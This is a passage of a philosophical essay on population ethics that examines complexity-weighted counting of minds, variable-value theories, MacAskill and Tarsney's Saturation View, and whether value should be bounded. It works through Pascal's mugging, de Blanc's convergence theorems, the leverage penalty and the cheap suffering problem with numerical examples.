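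The result that n copies count n times relies on every address having the same length. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes a person whom a powerful being has copied, and who now needs an extra bit to specify which copy she is. If the address finds the pair first and then picks one of the two, each copy has half the original weight and the total stays the same. For copies scattered through a universe of fixed size, at places with nothing special about them, equal addresses are the more natural assumption. A universe a thousand times larger, however, needs addresses about 10 bits longer. Each inhabitant's weight then falls by a factor of a thousand, and the total does not grow, much as under average utilitarianism. (This also weakens Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by threatening an astronomical number of people.)

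As a moral rule, the weighting has implications that few people would accept. If two people suffer equally but one is at a place whose address is 20 bits longer, that person's pain counts for about a millionth as much. Doubling the thickness of a computer's wires also roughly doubles the number of places from which a program can read the same computation. A mind suffering on the thicker machine would therefore count about twice as much, although by Bostrom's test it has not split into two independent streams.

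### Uncomputability and the choice of language

No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose K is above a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Vidal and Delahaye reply that people already use Kolmogorov complexity in practice by approximating it. Compression software gives an upper limit, because a string's complexity can be no greater than the length of any program that reproduces it. This is less reassuring for comparing harms, because the estimate can only fall as an agent finds new similarities between victims, and an agent that wants to think well of its own conduct has a motive to keep looking for them. Heyman's net score subtracts one such quantity from another, and upper limits on both put no limit on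 the difference. Estimates of depth can rise or fall, since a newly found shorter program may run faster or slower than the old one.

K also depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For very long strings, this number hardly matters. Zenil regards the invariance as an advantage over older measures of information.

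The choice of description language can matter a great deal for harms. In the earlier example, the victims share a million bits and each has a hundred individual ones. If a language has a single command for everything they share, one victim scores about 100 and a thousand score about 100,000, so the rule is additive from the start. Both languages satisfy the invariance theorem, because translating between them takes about a million bits. A defender can insist on a simple language with no human details built in, but there are many simple languages, and no fact about the victims favours one of them. The problem is worse for UDASSA, where each extra bit halves an experience's weight, so a difference of 100 bits between languages can change that weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

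### Noise, complete sets and simple agony

If value is information, random experiences are the most valuable. Someone who is happy while watching static on a television would contribute more than someone equally happy watching a play, because no program can compress the static. By the same reasoning, torturing someone who is watching static would do more harm than torturing them with the television off. Heyman could avoid this by counting only the information in the emotion itself, but the theory deliberately includes what the emotion is about, and it needs to, since two people's joy may differ only in its object. Using logical depth instead removes the reward for noise but rewards long computations that help nobody.

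Adding different experiences can also lower the score. Suppose a very simple animal can have only a million different painful moments. Listing a random half of them takes about a million bits, one yes or no for each possible moment, but listing all of them takes very few, because "all of them" is a complete description. An agent could therefore reduce the measured suffering to almost nothing by inflicting the missing half. To prevent this, a defender of the measure might score a collection by its most informative part, so that adding an experience could never reduce the total.

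A more basic doubt is that intense pain can be simple. A severe headache can drive out almost every other thought. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe, while a music lover's mild disappointment with a long opera takes 100,000. If information content measures intensity, the disappointment is a hundred times worse. The headache may contain more detail than the sufferer could put into words, such as rapid changes in its location and rhythm. But a defender of the measure would need evidence that such detail always increases with severity, and a steady pain can be worse than a fluctuating one.

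Heyman's scaling factor is a partial answer because it takes intensity as a separate input. If it were applied within groups of similar experiences, joint information would be used only to measure how much they overlap. The headache would keep its full badness until it was repeated, and the music lover's disappointment would no longer count as worse for being complex. This kind of theory still needs a rule for how steeply to discount overlap, and description length gives no reason to think that a second identical headache should count for almost nothing.

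## Value that levels off as similar lives accumulate

Theories of population ethics from the 1980s directly assume that each additional life adds less value as the population grows, whether or not the lives are alike. A newer theory, the Saturation View, applies this discount only to lives or experiences that resemble others. Both approaches are easiest to defend for good lives. It is harder to say whether the badness of suffering should level off too.

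### Variable-value theories

Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise between total and average utilitarianism in 1983. The simplest theory of this kind ranks populations by

V = w̄ · f(N)

where w̄ is average welfare, N is the number of people, and f rises with N but levels off. Let f(N) = N/(N+1000). With only a few people, V is nearly proportional to total welfare, and with billions it is nearly equal to average welfare.

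The compromise avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, as intended. A thousand people at welfare 100 have a value of 50, while any number of people at welfare 1 has a value below 1. The compromise has problems when other people join a population whose lives are already excellent.

| Population | Value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at welfare 100 | 50.0 |
| The same people, plus 1,000 at welfare 10 | 36.7 |
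| The same people, plus 10 at welfare −10 | 49.7 |

If a rule gives less value to each extra life as similar lives accumulate, it can imply that adding a thousand people with good lives makes the outcome much worse, even though this harms nobody. It can even rank this below adding ten people whose lives are not worth living, which is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion. According to *Revisiting variable value population principles*, Arrhenius proved in 2000 that a whole class of such rules has this implication. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson later showed that, under a mild further condition, any rule that ranks populations of the same size by total welfare implies either the Sadistic Conclusion or the Repugnant Conclusion.

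Parfit was looking for a theory, which he called "Theory X", that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without other unacceptable implications. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, argued that no such theory exists. If adding good lives never makes things worse, and a more equal distribution with a higher total is always better, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. Ng therefore recommended total welfare for impartial comparisons. He also described a dampened rule like the one above, which he called Theory X′, and acknowledged that it gives up the principle that adding good lives never makes things worse.

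In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Sider (1991) replied to Hudson's argument that every such compromise fails in this way. Geometrism, the theory that favours the better off, is a compromise that avoids this failure. It ranks people with good lives from best to worst and gives each, say, 90% of the weight of the one before. People at welfare 100 can then contribute up to 1,000 in total, and people at welfare 1 up to 10. A new person at welfare 10 is ranked below everyone at 100 and adds a little value, never subtracting any. Geometrism also escapes the theorem of Blackorby and colleagues because it does not rank populations of the same size by total welfare, but this also makes it hard to accept.

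None of these rules depends on what the lives are like. They discount the ten-thousandth life by the same amount whether it is unlike any before it or an exact copy of an earlier one.

### The monoculture problem

Two imagined futures have the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Forethought argues that almost every existing theory implies that Homogeneity is better.

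Two conditions from the additivity theorem, Pareto and Anonymity, together imply that Homogeneity is the better future. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole population is a composer at welfare 97, a sailor at 98 and a teacher at 100. By Pareto, raising the composer and the sailor to 100 while they remain a composer and a sailor would be an improvement. By Anonymity, only the welfare levels matter, so the improved world is exactly as good as a world with three copies of the teacher. Three copies of the teacher are therefore better than the original three people.

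This argument does not involve adding up welfare. Average utilitarians must also prefer Homogeneity because its average welfare is higher, and egalitarians must prefer it because it is perfectly equal. Someone who prefers Variety can accept the first step, in which the same kinds of life go better, but must reject the second, in which replacing a composer with a teacher does not affect the outcome's value.

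Human societies have never faced this choice, because attempts to impose uniformity have tended to make people worse off. A civilisation that could build digital minds might face it, since it could search for the design with the most welfare per unit of resources and then copy it endlessly.

However, one commenter on Forethought's replies suggests that friendship between different people is part of what makes a life go well. If so, a population of duplicates would miss out on the best life, and an additive theorist would instead fill the universe with copies of a whole community, or of an improved Earth. The commenter finds this much less troubling than copies of one blissful mind.

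William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's draft, offers several reasons to think that variety matters in itself. It seems a great loss if some wonderful kind of experience never occurs because another kind is very slightly better. The first time anyone reaches the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. Most people given an enormously long life would probably choose many kinds of joy over repeating their single best moment, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If we should judge an outcome as if we would live every life in it, the same preference favours variety across lives.

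A commenter on Forethought's forum post suspects double counting. The welfare levels in the example already include whatever people gain from novelty, but readers who imagine endless repetition find it hard not to imagine boredom too. Another commenter, on Forethought's replies, proposes a choice between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either before. This commenter would pick the better one every time. The test is fairer than MacAskill's because memories of earlier rounds can't spoil later ones. Some people would still occasionally choose the lesser experience to have a more varied life. They have the preference that the Saturation View depends on, and MacAskill concedes that the view won't persuade people who lack it.

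### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill developed the theory with Christian Tarsney, and Forethought published the draft in April 2026. Its basic units can be whole lives, but MacAskill leans towards experiences. The value of a world depends on them in four steps:

1. Every experience has a type, which is a point in a space of possible kinds of experience. Similar types are close together, so awe at a mountain lies near awe at a cathedral and far from the taste of soup.
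2. Each experience adds intensity at its own point in proportion to its welfare. It also adds smaller amounts at nearby points, up to a limited distance called its reach.
3. A concave function φ converts the total intensity at each point into illumination, which starts at 0 and approaches 1.
4. The value of the world is the illumination of the whole space, added up with each point weighted by how much value is available there.

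MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel above which someone has hung an array of tiny lamps. The first few experiences of a kind brighten their part of the wheel noticeably, while near-duplicates make less and less difference. In a simplified form of the draft's notation, the intensity at a point s is

I(s) = Σ uᵢ · κ(d(tᵢ, s)/R)

where uᵢ is the welfare of experience i, tᵢ is its type, d is the distance between types, and R is the reach, which may be larger for better experiences. The function κ falls from 1 at the experience's own point to 0 at the edge of its reach. The value of the world is then

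V = ∫ C(s) · φ(I(s)) dμ(s)

where C(s) is the cap, meaning the value available at s when it is fully lit, and μ measures the size of regions. The caps have a finite total, which V can approach but never pass. (By default, the full formula subtracts a matching integral for bad experiences.)

The draft adds two conditions to this structure. First, there must always be some fixed amount of value that no single type of experience can contribute, so copies of one experience can never bring a world arbitrarily close to the maximum. Second, the best world made up entirely of barely good experiences must be less valuable than a world of better experiences could be. This second condition, which MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, is how the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

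### A model with nine cells

A three-by-three grid illustrates the theory, with each cell representing a type of life. The centre cell is for barely good lives, whose welfare counts only towards their own cell. A life of any other type divides its welfare equally between its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonally. A type in the middle of a side reaches six cells, and a type in a corner reaches four. All caps are 1, and φ(x) = x/(x+1).

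One life at welfare 6, of a type in the middle of a side, adds an intensity of 1 to each of six cells. Each of those cells then has an illumination of 0.5, so the world has a value of 3. An exact copy doubles the intensity, which raises the illumination of each of those cells to 2/3 and the value to 4. Further copies add value, but the other three cells stay dark, so the total never reaches 6. Lives of all eight outer types together light all nine cells, so their value can approach 9.

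| Lives at welfare 6 | All of one side type | Equal numbers of eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.33 | 7.45 |
| 80 | 5.93 | 8.81 |
| 800 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

Raising welfare does not make the uniform world as valuable as the varied one. If eight identical people lived at welfare 600 instead of 6, their world would have a value of 5.99, still well below the 7.45 of the world with eight varied people at welfare 6.

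### Soft saturation and tiny reach

The grid exaggerates how quickly value levels off. Its second copy adds only a third as much as the first life, whereas MacAskill thinks a second copy of a blissful life should add almost as much as the first. He thinks the same of a near-copy that differs only in the colour of a background object. This avoids the problem of the simulated rooms with different wallpaper, since on his view a trivial difference hardly changes a life's value.

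He calls this gradual start soft saturation, and a theory can get it in two ways. One is to set the scale so high that φ stays almost straight over any realistic number of lives. For example, under a rule of the form n/(n+10³⁶), it takes 10³⁶ similar lives to get halfway to the cap, so the value of ten billion falls short of their additive total by about one part in 10²⁶.

The other way is to change the shape of the curve. MacAskill suggests

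φ(x) = x / (1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

which is the grid's x/(x+1) when k = 1. With a larger k, the curve stays straight for longer and then bends more sharply. In the table, the weight of the next life is how much a small addition contributes compared with the same addition to an empty region.

| Intensity x | φ with k = 1 | Weight of next life | φ with k = 10 | Weight of next life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 83% | 0.100 | 100% |
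| 0.5 | 0.333 | 44% | 0.500 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 25% | 0.933 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 11% | 0.9999 | 0.05% |

With k = 10, lives count almost fully until the region is halfway to its cap. If intensity then increases fourfold, the weight of the next life falls to 1/2,000. The curve is close to a rule that counts every life in full up to a quota and ignores any beyond it. This suits someone who wants ordinary choices to come out as they would on the additive view, but it makes the results depend heavily on where the quota is set.

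The view is also nearly additive in a different way, because each experience has a tiny reach. The draft requires that any one experience can light at most a very small share τ of the available value, so n experiences can light at most n × τ. If τ is 10⁻²⁴, a trillion experiences would light no more than a trillionth of the total, even if no two were alike. Two small populations would then rarely light the same region, and when their regions don't overlap, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. Ng's rule almost never has this property. The nine-cell grid doesn't illustrate it either, because every outer type also lights the centre. MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells.

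This weakens the Egyptology objection. The lives of the ancient Egyptians would affect the value of having a child today only if the child's experiences were very similar to theirs and an astronomical number of such experiences had already occurred. MacAskill adds that if trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to take that into account before making another.

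The theory does not determine the scale, though, and value is nearly additive only if the scale is set far above the number of similar experiences that have already occurred. For simple pleasures such as warmth or a full stomach, that number may be very large. Tarsney and Thomas's estimate of how many mammals have lived gives a rough idea of its size.

If value levels off only at a high enough scale, the view mostly matters for what a very large civilisation should do. Forethought's replies suggest that only a narrow range of futures would be excellent, because even a great diversity of joyful lives derived from human ones might cover only a small part of the space of possible lives. People acting separately might also fail to reach an excellent future. If everyone sensibly chose the same best life, the world would end up uniform, even though they might all have preferred an agreement to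 live differently from one another.

### Whether anyone benefits

Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's summary, thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. The only reason anyone could give that person is that the universe is now more varied, though "absolutely no one benefits from this variety."

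In the grid, if the eight identical people at welfare 600 became the eight varied people at welfare 6, each would lose 99% of their welfare, yet the model would count the change as an improvement. With soft saturation, a similar result would require a population large enough to saturate its part of the space, and eight people are too few.

MacAskill replies that the claim that Variety is better concerns the pattern of value in the world, not what is better for each person. He argues that anyone who rules out such claims must also deny that art, knowledge or the natural environment has value apart from its effects on welfare. That is a fair point about consistency, but many additive theorists already deny that these things have such value. People who value nature for its own sake may also doubt that its value could justify making every person worse off.

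His other reply returns to choices within a life. Someone who chooses many different joys spends some moments on less than the best joy available. This is no real objection to her choice, because her life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as utilitarians often say, Thornley's objector is in the same position as one of those moments. But the comparison is weak on the most important point, because the woman who has a lesser joy today also has the different joys of other days, whereas the composer never experiences anything of the teacher's life. A commenter on Forethought's summary adds that the old complaint about utilitarians ignoring the separateness of persons applies far better here than to the additive view, which counts each person's welfare for that person's sake, whatever others feel.

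Thornley's objection is harder to answer when nobody could find out about the variety. Imagine two people on planets that will never be in contact. In one outcome, both spend the evening at a concert. In the other, one goes to the concert and the other swims in a warm sea, which gives exactly as much welfare as the concert. Neither person has any reason to prefer one outcome to the other. No third person exists, so nobody is looking down on both planets and enjoying the variety in the second outcome. On the Saturation View, the second outcome is still slightly better.

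A supporter of the view can answer that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either. The additive theorist also takes a standpoint that no individual occupies, and she chooses to add welfare when she could average it or give priority to the worst off. She can reply that somebody feels each thing she adds, whereas nobody feels the difference between a concert and a swim on separate planets. This asymmetry is real, but it also counts against valuing equality between people who will never know of each other, so it will persuade only those who are willing to give that up too.

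### Counting for less because of others

Another commenter on Forethought's summary has an identical twin who has led a very similar life, and asks whether he therefore has less moral worth than other people. With soft saturation, one twin's effect on the value of the other's life would be far too small to matter. The more serious worry is about people whose lives resemble billions of others.

If whole lives were the basic units, the view could favour helping people with very unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off and stood to gain more. MacAskill takes this as a major reason to treat experiences as the units instead. Much of the difference then disappears, because an eccentric's good meals and restful nights are as common as anyone's. But her rare pleasures would still take priority over common ones if the value of the common ones had nearly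 levelled off.

A saturating rule might also seem to favour inequality. If a billion people have similar, fairly good lives, it might seem best to give all the spare resources to one of them, so that the world also includes a tycoon's life. MacAskill answers that welfare is not part of an experience's type, so making someone better off does not by itself add variety. When variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement. He accepts that an unequal world can be better if it is varied enough, just as someone who values art might prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal one without any.

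A third commenter objects that a single new pleasure, such as the first sweet anyone has ever eaten, could outweigh bliss for any number of people if others had already experienced that kind of bliss often enough. The view does imply this, and soft saturation affects when it happens. Suppose that each type lights one region, that all caps are equal, that x = 1 corresponds to 10³⁶ excellent lives, and that the new pleasure is worth a thousandth of such a life. With k = 1, the new pleasure would outweigh all possible further bliss of the old kind once about 10⁷⁵ of those lives had existed. With k = 10, it would do so after about 6 × 10³⁹. The sharper curve (k = 10) keeps ordinary lives free of any discount for longer, but reaches the extreme result far sooner.

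The size of the universe also matters, because distant lives count towards saturation. In an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every kind of good experience presumably occurs infinitely often, so the value of each kind has already reached its limit and no further joy can improve anything. MacAskill's draft considers accepting this, but he prefers to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. An extra joy is then an infinitely small improvement, which is enough to break a tie between otherwise equal options. An agent that gives some ordinary probability to a finite universe would in practice act as if it lived in one, because only there would its choices make more than an infinitely small difference.

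### Who draws the map

The view's results depend on which experiences count as similar, how large each region is and how much value each can hold. MacAskill openly chooses these features to fit his moral judgments, and for now describes them "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want."

One commenter on Forethought's forum post calls low-welfare confinement an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might well come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill has some independent support for it, because the range of barely positive welfare is tiny compared with the range above it, and some experiences, such as creative insight, may not exist in barely good forms. But this support applies only to single experiences. A whole life can contain great joys and great miseries that almost cancel out, so a population of barely good lives could include every kind of joy.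 If experiences are the units, the view implies that enough such lives would be better than fewer wonderful ones. MacAskill accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion because he does not find it repugnant.

Choosing experiences as the units also changes what counts as a monoculture. A commenter on Forethought's summary imagines a single life that includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship, art and every other major kind of good experience. Copies of that life might have more value than a varied population of specialists. Copying one rich life may be nearly ideal if the theory groups experiences into broad kinds. If it distinguishes them very finely, every unusual hobby adds value, and novelty begins to count for its own sake. Whole lives would be better units for explaining what is wrong with Homogeneity, but using them would again favor eccentrics.

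Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea of drawing such a map in advance. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, the essay argues that variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways. A theorist who ranks futures today would have to know what people have yet to discover. This is a good reason to distrust any detailed map and to keep many ways of living open. But it does not settle which of two futures is better once discovery is over, as it is in Variety and Homogeneity. If variety matters only as a means of discovery, a civilisation that had found the best life would have no reason not to copy it.

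### A ceiling or a logarithm

Someone who accepts the map and agrees that near-duplicates should add less and less value might still doubt that their total value has a limit. A commenter on Forethought's summary asks why φ should approach a ceiling when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. The commenter thinks an impartial observer would be glad of one more happy person, however many similar people there were.

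A logarithm would be enough to make Variety better than an equally large and equally happy Homogeneity. In the nine-cell grid with φ(x) = ln(1+x), eight varied lives at welfare 6 have a value of 16.2, compared with 13.2 for eight copies of one side type. But fourteen copies overtake the varied lives, with a value of 16.25, whereas no number of copies would overtake them if φ(x) were x/(x+1). Under a logarithm, the Repugnant Conclusion would also return unless something else limited the value of barely good lives, although it would require vastly more such lives.

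MacAskill explains the ceiling by saying that there is only so much terrain to light up, but that doesn't explain why each part of the terrain should have a maximum brightness. The ceiling rests on a stronger judgment than the preference for Variety, namely that some varied worlds are better than any number of copies of one excellent life. A person who thinks that enough copies would eventually be better can value variety and still choose the logarithm, but she would then need another answer to fanaticism.

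## Whether there is a limit to how bad things can get

With either a logarithm or a ceiling, the millionth similar harm counts for less than the first. The difference between them matters once an agent weighs outcomes by their probability. If disvalue has no limit, as with a logarithm, then at any probability, however small, a large enough harm is worse than a given certain harm. Tiny chances of vast harm can then decide every choice. If disvalue has a limit, an agent in a world close to that limit has almost no reason to prevent further suffering. Anyone who ranks outcomes must accept one of these results or change how values combine with probabilities.

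### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far larger than the one in the dust-speck puzzle. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But an agent that counts every death in full must multiply the number of deaths by the probability that the threat is real, and the result is enormous unless that probability is roughly one in 3↑↑↑↑3 or smaller.

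Yudkowsky described the case using an AI that prefers simple hypotheses. Under Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of this kind, a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe starts with a probability of about 2^(−K). An extra 20 bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely, but a huge number can have a very short description.

| Lives at stake | Bits of complexity needed to cancel the stakes |
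|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (a quintillion) | 60 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol) | 332 |
| 10 to the power of a googol (a googolplex) | More than a googol |

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky grants that the first two rows are harmless, because a full description of a being who runs our universe as a simulation could well take more than 332 bits. For the same reason, he thinks Bostrom's version in *Pascal's mugging*, where the mugger offers a quintillion happy days, is too modest to raise the problem. But the description could hardly take a googol bits, and including a googolplex adds very little to its length because the number is easy to define.

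The possibility that the stranger will kill the people if the agent pays cancels out the threat to kill them if the agent doesn't only if the two are equally likely to an absurd number of decimal places, and the stranger's words are at least slight evidence for one over the other. Yudkowsky also considers assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that require a lot of computing. That would block the threat, but it would also suggest that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing.

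A logarithmic valuation does not help either. The number of threatened deaths is an exponential tower of 3s with unimaginably many levels, and taking its logarithm removes only about one of them. The problem can also arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint and justifies his request using only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

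### When expected values do not exist

An agent that gives every computable hypothesis some probability faces the same problem even if nobody makes such a threat. Suppose its hypotheses have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the corresponding harms are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the expected harm is 2, although the harms have no upper limit. If the harms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, every hypothesis contributes 1 and the sum grows without limit. The expected harm is therefore finite only if the harms grow slowly enough compared with how fast the probabilities shrink.

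de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for an agent of this kind they never do. The agent knows some facts about its environment and gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits them. Its utility function is computable and has no limit. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs.
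2. B overtakes every computable function again and again. If some computable function always stayed above B, a program could look up its own place in the list and output a number larger than that function allows, which is a contradiction.
3. The agent's probabilities may shrink, but never faster than some computable function allows.
4. For each program that produces a number, there is a hypothesis that fits the known facts and leads to an outcome whose utility is at least that large in absolute size.
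5. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute size, so the sum never settles.

A computable utility function therefore has well-defined expected values for such an agent only if it is bounded. This rules out the logarithm as well as the additive rule.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If the agent's utility is unbounded only in the direction of harm, every policy's expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. The agent then cannot use expected utility to choose among paying the mugger, refusing, and anything else. This is worse than fanaticism, because a fanatical agent still has a preference.

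The 2009 theorem covers only utilities that depend on the agent's own perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption, comparing it to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about victims it will never observe, although Yudkowsky's argument suggests that its expected-utility sums can similarly fail to converge.

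De Blanc lists some ways to avoid this problem. An agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can compute. One example of such a function is the Kolmogorov complexity of everything the agent perceives, which has no upper limit but still has a finite expected value. In the paper's example, each program in a list has half the probability of the one before. The millionth program's output has a complexity of roughly 20 bits at most, plus a constant, so complexity grows far more slowly than probability shrinks. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution is a bounded utility function.

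### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to refuse the mugger while still counting every death in full. He first proposed it in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, according to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*. Only a handful of people can be solely responsible for what happens to N others, so if N is vast, a randomly chosen person has only about a 1 in N chance of being in that position. An agent should start from that probability, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. The expected number of deaths is then roughly N × 1/N = 1, whatever number the stranger names, and the general implausibility of his story reduces it much further.

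The agent also needs the usual complexity penalty. If it used only the leverage penalty, the possibility of saving N people would contribute one expected life, the possibility of saving N + 1 would contribute another, and the sum over all such possibilities would again be infinite.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that no evidence could overcome such a small starting probability. Suppose the stranger opens a fiery hole in the sky to prove his powers. An agent that gave his claim a starting probability of one in a googolplex would need more than a googol bits of evidence, which is more than human senses could take in. The agent would therefore have to keep believing that he cannot save a googolplex people. It would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fits all the observations, if the theory implied that our descendants could create a googolplex people and that their existence depends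 on us.

A partial reply is that if the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, seeing it multiplies the probability that the stranger is honest by a billion. The expected number of lives saved rises by the same factor, so the agent pays. Its behaviour then depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the stranger chose. Yudkowsky still finds it odd to hand over money while claiming to be almost certain that this achieves nothing. He would rather treat the hole in the sky as a sign that his original probability was a mistake.

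The penalty matters much less for stakes the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The starting probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. It takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome that, and a person gets far more than 226 bits by looking around a room on Earth.

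The proposal limits the product of harm and probability, so it doesn't imply that any victim counts for less. This appeals to additive theorists, but it relies on a contested view about how likely an agent is to be in an influential position. The proposal resembles UDASSA, in which each inhabitant of a larger universe has less weight. Yudkowsky called the proposal his best current idea but considered the problem far from solved.

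### How a limit restrains small probabilities

A limit on value restrains small probabilities directly. Suppose two acts have the same result unless some event of probability p occurs. If it occurs, one act leads to an outcome of value V₁ and the other to an outcome of value V₂. The difference in expected value is

p × (V₁ − V₂) ≤ p × (Vmax − Vmin)

where Vmax and Vmin are the upper and lower limits of value. Suppose one death, counted alone, has a value of −1, and the limits are a trillion on either side of zero. An event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can then change expected value by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, or a fifty-millionth of a death. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

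The higher the limit, the weaker this protection is. Suppose n deaths have a disvalue of n/(1 + n/L), which is close to n when n is small and approaches the limit L when n is large.

| Limit L | Most that a threat with probability 10⁻²⁰ can count for | Existing deaths at which one more counts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁸ deaths | 9 × 10¹² |
| 10²⁰ | 1 death | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 10³⁶ | 10¹⁶ deaths | 9 × 10³⁶ |

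Raising the limit always makes an agent discount later deaths less, but it also makes the agent more fanatical about unlikely threats. With a limit of 10³⁶, a threat with one chance in a hundred million trillion can count for more than the death of everyone alive today. In practice, this agent would be as fanatical as an additive one about every threat that physics plausibly allows. With a limit of 10¹², an agent would safely ignore a threat that unlikely but would soon give each further death very little weight. If the 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals in Tarsney and Thomas's estimate all counted as similar deaths, one more would have about two trillionths of the weight of the first.

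A bound also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. For example, if a rescuer can free a fraction 1 − 1/t of some prisoners by acting on day t, and none by waiting forever, then waiting one more day is always better. There is no best day to act, even though the fraction freed never exceeds one. Because of cases like this, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the utility function of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, to be continuous.

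### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the Saturation View is how it treats very bad worlds. If suffering saturates, then once enough of it exists, adding any amount of similar suffering along with one barely good life can make the world better. He calls this the cheap suffering problem.

Suppose L in the formula above is 10³⁶ and the world already contains 10⁶⁰ similar lives of suffering. A trillion more would together add a disvalue of about 10⁻³⁶, compared with 1 for the first such life. A single barely good life worth 0.001 would easily outweigh all trillion if the value of similar good lives has not saturated.

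Someone might blame this on the Saturation View's treatment of similarity, but Forethought gives a case that affects any theory with a lower limit. An agent thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. It can do nothing, or it can choose an act that has one of two results:

- If the universe is empty, the act creates one barely good life.
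- If the universe is full of suffering, the act creates a trillion more lives of suffering.

With the same numbers, the act has an expected benefit of 0.0005 and an expected harm of about 5 × 10⁻³⁷, so an agent that maximises expected value should choose it. MacAskill concludes that we must accept fanaticism, accept that additional suffering can count for almost nothing, or stop maximising expected value. He suggests reducing the problem by setting the lower limit astronomically low, so that suffering counts for so little only in situations where our intuitions may be unreliable. This is reasonable, but it gives up most of the protection against small probabilities dominating decisions.

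An agent could apply the limit only to the suffering that its own act adds, so that existing suffering would not affect how bad the act is. But if an act that kills n people has a disvalue of V = n/(n+10), killing a hundred people in one act has a disvalue of 0.91, while killing them one at a time has a total disvalue of 9.1. The agent would have a reason to combine its harms into a single act, even though the same people would die.

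### A limit on goods but not on harms

Many people find it easier to believe that the value of joy has a limit than that the badness of agony does. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit examines a view of this kind, on which the value of having more good lives within a given period approaches a limit but the badness of suffering does not. On this view, one more person's agony is just as bad however many others are in agony.

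Parfit rejects the view that the value of good lives in any period has a limit but the badness of wretched lives does not, because it leads to what he calls the Absurd Conclusion. He imagines a vast population in which nearly everyone has an excellent life, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. To illustrate, suppose N billion excellent lives in the same century have a value of 100 × N/(N+10), and each wretched life has a value of −1.

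| How ten trillion people live | Value of the good lives | Value of the wretched lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion in each of a thousand centuries | 50,000 | −1,000 | 49,000 |
| All in the same century | 99.9 | −1,000 | −900 |

Both outcomes contain the same lives in the same proportions and differ only in when the people live, yet one is very good and the other very bad. A defender can remove the dependence on dates by setting a single limit for all of history. But then the total is about −900 in both cases, and any civilisation with a fixed share of wretched lives, however small, becomes terrible if it grows large enough.

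MacAskill considers three ways for the Saturation View to treat suffering:

- Good saturates, but suffering adds up without limit.
- Both saturate, with limits of the same size.
- Both saturate, but the limit on badness is larger than the limit on goodness.

If suffering adds up without limit, the view fails to achieve much of what it was meant to. Most strikingly, it implies what MacAskill calls the Fanatical Reverse Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the conclusion that a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a guaranteed billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a one in Graham's number chance of very many lives that are only barely bad. That chance is minute, since Graham's number is vastly larger than the numbers in Pascal's mugging.

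The arithmetic is simple. Let the certain suffering have disvalue S, let the bliss have value G, and let each barely bad life have disvalue ε. If M of those lives exist with probability p, the guaranteed suffering is the better option whenever

M > (S + G) / (pε)

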